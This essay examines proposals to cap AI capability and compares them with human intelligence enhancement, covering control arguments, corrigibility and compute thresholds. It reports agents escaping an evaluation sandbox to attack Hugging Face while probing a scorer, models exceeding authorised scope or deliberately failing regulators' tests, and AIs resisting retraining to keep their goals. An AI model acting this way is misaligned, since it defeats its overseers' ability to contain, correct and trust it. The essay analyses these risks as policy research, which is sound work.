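# Limiting a civilisation's intelligence to avoid AI risk, and whether enhancing human intelligence is comparably dangerous

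## What limiting intelligence means

A capability limit is an enforced ceiling on how capable the minds a society creates may be. The idea is older than the computer, but it has become a practical proposal in the 2020s because several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask governments to forbid machines much more capable than people, arguing that nobody could control them. One question is whether a society needs such a ceiling and could keep it. Another is whether minds more capable than today's, if they are dangerous when engineers build them, are also dangerous when doctors or parents create them by raising human intelligence.

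Advocates of a ban on superhuman AI differ over enhancing human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for a ban. They hold that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They also want to make humans smarter. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, ranks human enhancement as the most promising of several investments to make after a shutdown, though no substitute for one. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, wants a similar ban on AI, but in the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human (2025) he lists "the bioengineering of humans, and eugenics" among the things humanity has already limited, and offers those limits as a precedent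 for AI.

### The basic terms

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems that are limited by thinking, such as working out why a bridge will fail, rather than by strength, stamina or money. This definition follows *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on human intelligence amplification, and applies to people, machines and groups. It leaves out goals, so anyone who thinks a very intelligent machine would also want something harmful has to argue for that separately. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses the pair of smuggling their conclusion into the meaning of the word "intelligence". *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2020) distinguishes being very intelligent from being a general agent, which can act in many different contexts. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess,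 shogi and Go better than any person but does nothing else.

Human enhancement is any method that makes living or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be, such as a drug or a choice among embryos. Its advocates measure the gain in IQ points. IQ tests set the average at 100 and one standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) at 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a person at 130 scores higher than about 98 per cent of the population, and about one person in 2,300 scores 150 or more. *HIA and X-risk part 2* discusses gains of 30 or 50 points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. But the scale only ranks people against other people. It has no true zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 50 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100, and nobody has a sound way to use the scale for a machine whose strengths and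 weaknesses match no person's.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. A single AGI could replace a company's lawyer, programmers and head of sales. Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, so it would negotiate better than the best diplomats and design better than the best engineers. Aguirre objects that "human-level" is vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Under his definition, a lawmaker could ban the combination and still permit what he calls Tool AI, systems that may be extremely capable but lack at least one of those properties.

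An agent is aligned if the people affected could accept its goals. Control is people's ability to understand, correct, overrule and stop an agent, whatever its goals are. An agent can be aligned without being under control, such as a medical AI that aims at patients' recovery but that no hospital can switch off. It can also be under control but misaligned, like a saboteur in a locked cell. Advocates of a capability limit fear an agent that is neither aligned nor under control, because it could bring about an existential catastrophe. This means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Existential risk is the risk of such an outcome. A war that killed fifty million people would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe, since the survivors could rebuild.

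An enforceable limit on machines has to be set on something measurable, and most proposals use the amount of computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training creates or improves a model, the program at the core of an AI system. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Two thousand AI chips, each sustaining 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

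### Three meanings of a civilisation's intelligence

A proposal to limit "a civilisation's intelligence" could refer to its peak ability, its thinking capacity or its techne, and these can grow separately.

A society's peak ability is measured by the hardest problem that any single mind in it can solve. Most people picture this when they hear of a machine "smarter than Einstein", and a ban on superintelligence is primarily a ban on raising peak ability.

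Thinking capacity is the number of minds multiplied by their speed. A million copies of a machine that each think ten times as fast as a person do ten million person-years of thinking in a year, even if no copy is cleverer than a competent engineer. Number and speed are not interchangeable. A thousand average chess players working together would not play as well as a champion. Extra people do little to speed up a proof in which every step depends on the last, while thinking ten times as fast cuts ten years of such work to one.

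The chips used to train an AI model can also run it on a large scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it writes. Chips that spend 100 days training a model can therefore write up to three times as much text as it was trained on in the next 100 days. The 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example above would train a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The same chips could then write up to 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, roughly what a million people would say if they talked without pause. Real systems write less than this because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. Even at a tenth of that output, the models permitted under a ceiling on training would amount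 to a very large workforce.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, which they define as an individual's cognitive capacity, from techne, which is what people can do with their tools and institutions. They argue that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably. An accountant with a spreadsheet does in a minute what would have taken a Roman clerk weeks, though their brains are much the same. Techne also depends on how people are organised. Michael Nielsen gives the examples of Linux, Wikipedia and the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a crowd that voted on its moves over the internet. Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves, even though he could have beaten most of his opponents individually in minutes.

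Some writers conclude that techne is nearly all that matters. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, holds that the entire economy of people and machines improves technology, so asking whether intelligence can "explode" amounts to asking whether the economy can. Jebari and Lundborg expect that if machines overtake human techne, the transition will be prolonged and human organisations will be able to keep control. A forum post, *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, goes further, claiming that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner given enough time, which would leave no unbridgeable gap above the human level.

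If these writers are right, a ceiling on peak ability would restrict something that was never the main source of power. But the historical record supports their view less than it seems to, because peak ability hardly changed in the period they describe, so we can't use that period to learn what happens when it does. The argument from explanation has a different weakness, which is that understanding an idea is much easier than discovering it. Good physics students can learn general relativity in a year or two, but almost none of them would have discovered it.

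If a country capped its machines at the ability of its best living scientists and enforced the cap perfectly, it could still run millions of such machines, speed them up, and give them better laboratories and management. Aguirre's description of superintelligence includes systems that run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups more effective than any human organisation, so he would cap computation for running AI as well as for training it. Technical know-how (techne) would keep growing under both caps. Most advocates see this as the attraction, since medicine and science need not stop. But it also puts the limit under strain, because a society with more researchers and better tools gets steadily better at building the minds it has banned.

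The same distinctions apply to people. A handful of enhanced geniuses would raise peak ability but leave thinking capacity about where it was. Assuming a bell curve, a gain of 15 IQ points across the population would multiply the number of people above 145 by about seventeen, even if the most able person alive stayed as able as before.

### From Erewhon to the closed gates

The novelist Samuel Butler first published the idea in "Darwin among the Machines", an article he signed "Cellarius", which appeared in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. In the preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler traces the book to this article. In the novel, a traveller reaches a country that destroyed its advanced machinery centuries earlier, after a professor persuaded the public that machines would supplant mankind.

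The professor concedes that existing machines are harmless. He fears the speed of their improvement, which over a thousand years has been faster than that of any animal or plant. He answers the objection that machines only serve people by arguing that the servant becomes the master in steps too small to notice, and that people already depend on machines so heavily that suddenly losing them would bring anarchy. He concludes that the country must act early and accept the suffering, because delay will only deepen the dependence. A rival author replies that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, and that man is a "machinate mammal". He is defending techne, since on his account a ban on machines amputates part of the person.

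Butler's satire shows what the politics of banning machines might look like, though an invented country is not evidence about real ones. The Erewhonians ban everything invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they settle on after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil war kills perhaps half the population, and the opponents of machines win it using the newest weapons available. Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels later borrowed Butler's name for a crusade against computers. The crusade's chief commandment, as Sci Phi Journal quotes it, is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

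Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument from fiction into nonfiction with *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000). He grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. He considered escape into space and defensive shields, rejected both, and called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so a country that invents them arms its enemies. Joy admitted that compliance would be hard to check, especially when a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. He expected inspections on an unprecedented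 scale and strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

Joy's essay had already discussed human enhancement briefly. He warned that people who re-engineered themselves into separate and unequal species would threaten the equality on which democracy rests, although an engineered plague worried him more. His critics attacked his proposed remedy of relinquishment. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called the technologies inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, and the transhumanist Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic. Both replies depend on a ban being unenforceable, so they would be much weaker if a dangerous technology required something scarce and visible.

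A reader on an online forum later suggested a narrower idea to Yudkowsky, called "AGI throttling". If existential risk rises with some metric of intelligence, engineers could indirectly limit the risk by holding an AGI's intelligence at a chosen level. The reader asked whether anyone could build an AGI and set it at the human level. IQ cannot be that metric, for the reasons above. Risk also depends on the number of machines, since a million throttled copies would together be far more capable than one person. In a separate discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky judged that an AI not very far above the human level would probably improve itself into a strong superintelligence, unless its makers had built it to accept correction. If so, a throttle at the human level has little margin for error.

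Aguirre's proposal to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, first published in 2023 and revised in 2025, uses computation in place of the missing metric. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could verify and enforce hard caps through the existing supply chain. This partly answers Kurzweil and More. Aguirre writes that humanity may one day build more powerful and more independent systems, but only once it has the science and institutions to do so safely, and the decision must be made by humanity as a whole.

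## Deciding whether a limit is needed: capability against control

A society needs a capability limit only if it has no other way to control more capable minds. The main case for a limit is therefore that the more capable an AI system becomes, the less people can control it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) develops the claim at length and predicts that as AI becomes more intelligent, more general and especially more autonomous, it will stop giving power to its owners and start absorbing power from them.

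*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject using Yampolskiy's four kinds of control. Suppose a manager tells an AI system to cut an office's electricity bill. Under explicit control, the system follows the words exactly and switches off the servers. Under implicit control, it has enough common sense to leave them running. Under intention-based control, it works out what the manager probably wants and looks for savings that the staff won't mind. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and does whatever it believes the manager would approve of. As the system does more of the interpreting, it becomes less likely to do something absurd but harder for the manager to predict, and people cannot reliably steer a system they cannot predict.

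Control also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats it as relative to who holds it and at what level, so a minister may control a department's policy without controlling its payroll. On this account, people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence, and this has long been possible. A ceiling on capability could not prevent every such loss, so the case for a ceiling depends on losses that people could not reverse.

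### What meaningful control requires

Aguirre's test for meaningful human control is whether people can understand what an AI system is doing, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. If the system ran a power grid, engineers would need to be able to find out why it was cutting supply to a district, tell it to put hospitals ahead of cost, forbid it to run down the reserve, reverse a particular cut, and turn it off and run the grid by hand.

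Some of these five abilities require more of people than others. Anyone can press an off switch without understanding the machine, as long as the machine does not interfere, but to override a bad decision an engineer has to recognise it in time. People might therefore still be able to shut a system down long after they can no longer supervise it. Shutdown alone is a crude form of control, and it gets cruder as more people depend on the system. For example, if nothing else can balance the grid, turning the system off will black out the city.

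### Aguirre's three arguments

Aguirre argues that control is inherently adversarial. It sets people against an entity that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he expects them to lose regardless of the constraints they start with. This assumes that the AI has goals that human control would frustrate. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, explains how an AI might come to have such goals without anyone intending it. Most goals are better achieved by an AI that keeps pursuing them, so an AI that has partly learned a goal often has an incentive to avoid further changes to it. For example, retraining a factory's output-maximising system to save energy would reduce the number of goods the factory makes, which is a worse outcome under the system's current goal.

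The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the general version of this premise. Leading arguments that AI will seek power rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the theorems offered to support it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, accepts that an AGI's goals may differ from ours but uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that it would more likely cooperate with people or avoid them than subjugate them. That argument concerns agents powerful enough to hurt each other, so it offers little reassurance if one side is far stronger, which is the case Aguirre has in mind. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, notes that the stronger party has often dictated the future. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because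 conquerors arrived with their own goals, while engineers have at least some influence over a machine's goals.

Hudson tries to use that influence to construct corrigible goals, which he defines as goals that give the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. Similarly, a builder who earns the same fee whether or not the client changes the plans has no reason to hide them from the client. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a narrower target than full alignment, because engineers would not have to specify everything people value. They would need an agent that stays open to correction and shuts down willingly when someone presses the shutdown button. If they could reliably build such an agent, the contest Aguirre describes would never begin, but they would still have to show that corrigibility survives in a system far more capable than the people testing it.

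Aguirre next argues that even if AI were perfectly aligned, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make human control impossible or meaningless. He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her rapidly expanding company. If she thinks about a question for ten minutes, more than eight hours of company time pass, and if she takes a week's holiday, nearly a year does. Clark explains in *Import AI 435* that the staff would develop well-meaning ways of working around her because they could not get anything done otherwise.

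The premise is that someone who cannot keep up with an agent cannot control it. Part of the problem is only speed, which the faster party can solve by waiting. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, an AI system does it in two, and checking the result takes a person ten. The whole job then takes 12 hours, which is about eight times faster rather than fifty. Checking takes up most of the time in this example, but control is still possible. Waiting doesn't help when the overseer lacks the ability to judge the work. A beginner at chess could study a grandmaster's sacrifice for a month and still not know whether it was sound. People can check some kinds of work that they could not have produced, such as a proof written out in small steps. A plan for reorganising an economy would be much harder to check, because its faults might take ten years to appear.

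The remaining argument is about the conditions in which companies develop AI. Competition gives each company a reason to skimp on control, businesses save money by delegating to machines, and AI systems might spread on their own. In the example above, a company that cuts its checking from ten hours to one finishes in three hours, while its careful rival takes 12. The argument assumes that nothing will restrain this competition. Of the three arguments, this one has the most familiar remedy, since governments already require airlines and drug companies to do safety checks that competition might otherwise lead them to skip. By itself, the argument supports enforceable rules, and a ceiling on capability is only one possible rule.

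*Control Inversion* is strongly worded, but Aguirre allows that engineers might achieve controlled superintelligence with formally verified systems, whose key properties they have proved mathematically, if they worked with extreme care and expanded capability gradually. He says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. He also expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be faster than most people assume, which would leave little time for that reversal. His case therefore supports a limit that lasts until the methods exist, and it would be much weaker if progress were slow.

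### Three replies

People already own software that is far better than they are at many things, and they haven't lost power to it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists this as the key objection to the argument that AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over to it. AI would also be able to take decisions that nobody handed over, by manipulating the situation. People would then have lost control of the future, and the future would go badly by human standards. The objection is to the step from delegation to loss of control. For example, nobody can check every operation of a navigation system, but the driver still chooses where to go.

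The newsletter Understanding AI makes a similar distinction for military systems. It predicts that machines will make more of the tactical decisions, as self-driving cars do from second to second, while generals continue to decide which part of the battlefield matters and what to attack. A reader objected that this assumes a limit to machine intelligence. If a system also became better than the generals at choosing targets, an army that kept its generals in charge would be at a disadvantage. The record of existing software cannot settle the dispute, because almost all of it is built for narrow tasks such as playing chess.

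In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether this would disempower people, a question this debate often skips. AI systems could gain power without people losing it. An AI system that earns money gains power in Bales's sense, because money serves many purposes, but if the economy grows by more than the system earns, people may become richer too. Whether they lose power anyway depends on whether they still control the army, the courts and the electricity supply.

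Another reply is that an aligned agent needs less control. Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. By alignment they mean that a system robustly pursues what its developers intend, so it would accept a correction. This seems to contradict Aguirre, but his test also requires people to understand the system well enough to know what to correct. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025), he says that people controlling a superintelligence would be "like a fern controlling General Motors", and that alignment is therefore probably necessary for people to survive it.

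Alignment could replace control in principle, but people would need to confirm that they had it. AI Impacts quotes an analogy by Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it, with no trusted adult to help. Honest candidates and crooks will both interview well, and he can't tell them apart. Developers of an ordinary AI system can notice a mistake and retrain the system, but if nobody can correct a system later, its developers have to get its goals right beforehand. Alignment then removes the need for control only if the evidence for alignment is extremely good.

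The most important reply for policy is that danger comes from a combination of properties rather than from intelligence alone. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the risk is greatest when a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties in his definition of AGI. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, a problem biologists struggled with for decades, but it does nothing else and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts autonomously, but only within a narrow job. A general assistant of modest ability can work on almost anything, but it comes back to its user often enough to be corrected. If any one of the properties is missing, people have a way to control the system that does not depend on being cleverer than it.

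On this view, people could control Tool AI even where it far exceeds human ability, though Aguirre accepts that it can still do harm. In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the same work, he compares a chainsaw, which is dangerous if misused, with a pet tiger. He regards systems with two of the properties as riskier than systems with one. He also wants any autonomous part of a tool to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

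The three properties may be difficult to separate. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that attempts to build increasingly powerful AGI agents will necessarily require autonomy, self-motivation and lifelong learning, so the risk comes with the intelligence. Aguirre concedes part of this, and told Clearer Thinking that a good poetry writer would probably be hard to build without general ability. Autonomy is also easy to add. A language model that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to a program that carries out its suggestions and reports the results. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, imagines giving such a system access to his email and bank account and telling it to make money overnight. If it took 20,000 actions and he spent ten seconds reviewing each, the review would take more than 55 hours.

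### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. METR, which measures AI capabilities, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

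By Aguirre's test, OpenAI's boundaries failed and it understood what was happening a week late, though it could still act against the agents once it knew. The agents had all three of the properties he warns about, at a level well short of superintelligence. But METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which gives little support to the idea of a machine seeking power. It suggests that control can fail even when an AI isn't hostile, because a system can escape its limits while pursuing a mundane goal.

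In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that developers have not solved how to set boundaries for their most capable models. It is also evidence that a company can find such a fault before release and hold the model back, though this decision was voluntary and the company might not repeat it. Neither case isolates capability as the cause, since poor security around a weaker system might have led to a similar break-in.

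Uuk and colleagues examined the evidence more systematically, reviewing 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but the researchers could not tell whether the models were deceiving on purpose or reproducing patterns under artificial prompts. The evidence on autonomous replication was mixed, and the evidence on situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running, leaned against it.

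"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would hold in the real world, and a responsible experimenter may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The Hugging Face attack provides some of the missing real-world evidence because the agents reached a real company, but it is a single incident, and investigators cannot vary one factor at a time afterwards as experimenters can.

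On the other side, developers have rated the risk of misalignment in their own models as low. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment research bears on whether the risk could stay low. If AI systems can do much of the work of aligning their successors, gains in capability will also speed up safety research, and alignment might keep pace. But in both cases a developer is assessing its own systems and has a great deal of money at stake. Automated research also raises the problem of the eight-year-old again, since people would have to judge safety research done by machines whose own alignment was in doubt. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that self-assessment has some value, but a low rating would be more credible if it came from outsiders with full access.

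Clark works at Anthropic and so has some reason to resist Aguirre's conclusions, yet he writes that the arguments are getting harder to rebut because problems people predicted for years now appear in deployed systems. That is a fair reading of where the evidence points, but it does not establish that control must fail at some particular level of capability. The most important claim is about systems that people could not investigate or contain, and the failures observed so far come from systems where they still could.

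### When a limit is the right response

A limit is the right response if developers are about to build a system that combines autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, nobody can verify its goals beforehand, and people could not undo a failure. Trial and error would not work then, because people would have no chance to apply what they learned from the failure. The case for a limit is stronger when competition prevents any one developer from waiting. Aguirre accepts that delay would do harm, for example by postponing cures for disease, but he argues that almost everyone could still benefit from a superintelligence built later, whereas a fatal mistake would be irreversible.

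Alignment would make a limit on capability unnecessary if developers could show, while they could still correct a system, that its goals were acceptable and would stay so as it became more capable. An AI loyal to a tyrant would not meet this standard, because its goals would be unacceptable. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough evidence, since a deceptive system could imitate it. No developer has published evidence that meets this standard for a superhuman general agent.

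Restricting a system's design is less demanding. Carlsmith points out in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that people might get the benefits of superintelligent AI without building superintelligent agents, or might give up some benefits for safety. Restricted design works when a tool can do the job and users cannot easily add the property its designers left out. A protein-folding model meets these conditions because turning it into a general agent would mean building a different system. But users can add autonomy to a highly capable language model that anyone can download, so restricted design does not work in that case.

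## Choosing what to limit and at what level

A law that restricts AI has to limit something officials can check. Governments could limit a model's test scores, the computation used to train or run it, how independently it acts, or the harm it could do. They can count chips and operations before a model exists, but those counts are a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Test scores and capacity for harm are much closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure them until the model has been built, which may be too late for the most dangerous systems.

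### Test scores and the human level

The obvious place to cap AI ability is the human level. A regulator would test each new model and forbid any that outscored people. This measures ability directly, which counting chips does not. But a model's abilities are at very different levels, so "human level" is not a point on any scale.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is very probably better than any single mathematician at a set of research-level problems, but worse than people at unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 97.6 per cent on the 43 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzles that are all solvable by people, it scored 62.7 per cent in the standard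 set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

The foundation also ran Astra with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context during a long task, and the score rose to 99.9 per cent. A limit of, say, 90 per cent would have permitted Astra in one set-up and banned it in the other.

Aguirre complains that "human-level" leaves open which humans and which tasks, and this ambiguity is a practical problem for anyone drafting a law. A ban on AI that beats people at even one task would cover chess programs. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have outdone people at specialised tasks for decades. If the law covered only AI that beats people at every task, it would be easy to escape, because a system could be better than anyone at hacking,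 chemistry and persuasion and still be legal if it was worse than people at one unimportant task, such as solving crosswords.

A bill now before the US Congress compromises by setting the limit at "most fields", which requires a list of fields. Suppose the list has ten fields and a model beats people in five, including mathematics. The model is legal, because five out of ten is not most. If an official then splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same model beats people in seven fields out of twelve, and it becomes illegal without having changed.

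A ceiling would also give companies a reason to want low test scores, whereas they now want high ones and some train on questions that resemble the test. A developer could train a model to fail the official questions but still answer customers properly, or submit it without the software that improves its performance. The model might also mislead its examiners without being told to. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes research by the UK's AI Security Institute on "cheating", in which a model does things outside its task or against the rules. The institute's findings suggest that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve, so scores may be least reliable near the ceiling.

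### Training compute

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a government can detect it before it finishes, and perhaps before it starts. Both main numerical proposals rely on this, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

Aguirre gives 10²⁷ FLOP as an example of a cap on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2025), proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban worldwide. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and be monitored. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

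These numbers can be compared with the computation used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's freely downloadable model, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Larger models have used far more. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the biggest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The table gives how many chips it would take to do each amount of computation in 100 days, if each chip sustained 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

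| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or proposed limit | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban begins (Scher and colleagues) | 330 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,300 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B | 1,700 |
| 10²⁵ | Temporary pause in the US House bill | 3,300 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 13,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (estimate) | 165,000 |
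| 10²⁷ | Example of a cap (Aguirre) | 330,000 |

The MIRI team's limit would roll back AI training. Nobody could legally train another model like DeepSeek-R1, which used four times the permitted compute, let alone a successor to Grok 4. People could still use existing models, because the agreement is meant to preserve safe current applications. Aguirre's cap is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so it would have left developers some room to grow when he published it in March 2025. It is hard to tell whether it still would in late 2026, since companies seldom publish their training compute.

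Part of the gap comes from the proposals' different aims. Aguirre wants to keep powerful general tools but stop short of AGI, and he would use liability and safety rules for dangerous systems below the cap. The MIRI team wants to halt progress before any AI can automate AI research, which might happen well before superintelligence. The team also expects algorithms and data to improve before any agreement takes effect, so 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a more capable model than it does today. For the same reason, the agreement would prohibit research into more efficient algorithms.

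The rest of the gap is about how to act under uncertainty. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. They choose a low limit because one set too high could be catastrophic, while one set too low would only forgo some benefits. That is a good argument for caution, but it would support 10²³ just as well as 10²⁴. Neither proposal derives its number from a measurement of danger. The MIRI team allows negotiators to change its thresholds, and Aguirre's figure is only an example.

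With the common recipe of twenty training tokens per parameter, a developer with a thousand times more compute can train a model about 32 times larger on about 32 times as much text. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 90 billion parameters, and 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for nearly 3 trillion.

Training compute doesn't measure what a model is for. A weather model and an autonomous hacking agent count the same if their training took the same number of operations, though only the agent is a threat. Training compute also leaves out most of what happens after training, when developers connect a model to tools or give it longer to think about each answer. A small model can also learn a good deal from the outputs of a large one. If the large models of 2026 stayed in service under the MIRI team's agreement, they could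 produce training material for new models below the limit, unless officials also counted the computation used to produce it.

A developer might also try to stay under the threshold by splitting one run into several smaller ones and combining the results. Or it could do the arithmetic in whole numbers, because a FLOP is strictly an operation on numbers with a floating decimal point. The House bill closes this second loophole by counting "integer or floating-point operations", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But even a complete count gives a rough 4-bit calculation the same weight as a more precise 16-bit one.

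### Running speed

Aguirre's example of a cap on running finished models is 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A machine working at that rate would take about 116 days to reach his training cap of 10²⁷ operations, but less than three hours to reach the MIRI team's 10²⁴.

The running cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would let a machine run five million conversations or tasks at once, each at ten tokens a second, which is about three times the speed of speech. This assumes a model that uses 10¹² parameters for each token it writes. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, so the machine could produce 5 × 10⁷ tokens a second.

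This calculation assumes that the chips do useful arithmetic all the time and ignores the extra work of handling long documents. Real chips spend much of their time moving data. If they achieved a fifth of their theoretical speed, the figure would be one million streams. The figure also depends on the size of the model. The same chips could run ten times as many streams with a model that has 10¹¹ active parameters. Active parameters are those used to generate a given token, and in many recent models they are a small fraction of the total.

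Five million streams is a large workforce. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If each stream did as much per hour as one person, five million of them running day and night would do the work of about 22 million employees. The cap would stop that workforce from growing further, but AI could still do a large share of the office work in a country that adopted it.

The cap also does not stop a single copy from thinking very fast. A stream that wrote 1,000 tokens a second would run at roughly 300 times the speed of speech. With the same model, it would use 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 50,000 such streams would fit under the cap. If this speed is itself dangerous, a law would have to limit the speed of each stream as well as total computation.

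Developers could get round a running cap by dividing the work. Ten data centres that each obeyed the 10²⁰ cap could run fifty million streams between them, so the law would have to specify whether the cap applies to a data centre, a company or a model. If it applied to companies, they could divide the work among subsidiaries. A cap on everyone's combined computation would avoid this, but somebody would have to ration the running time.

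### Autonomy

Rules about autonomy limit what a system may do without a person. They address the fear of losing control more directly than any limit on the number of computing operations. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable, even if they had been careful, for harm caused by systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. More limited and controllable systems would get a safe harbour from that liability. This would give companies a financial reason to leave autonomy out, without forbidding it.

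An earlier US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also treats autonomy as a warning sign. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, its evaluation programme would have to assess systems that can operate on their own for long periods, can match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and might modify themselves to evade human control.

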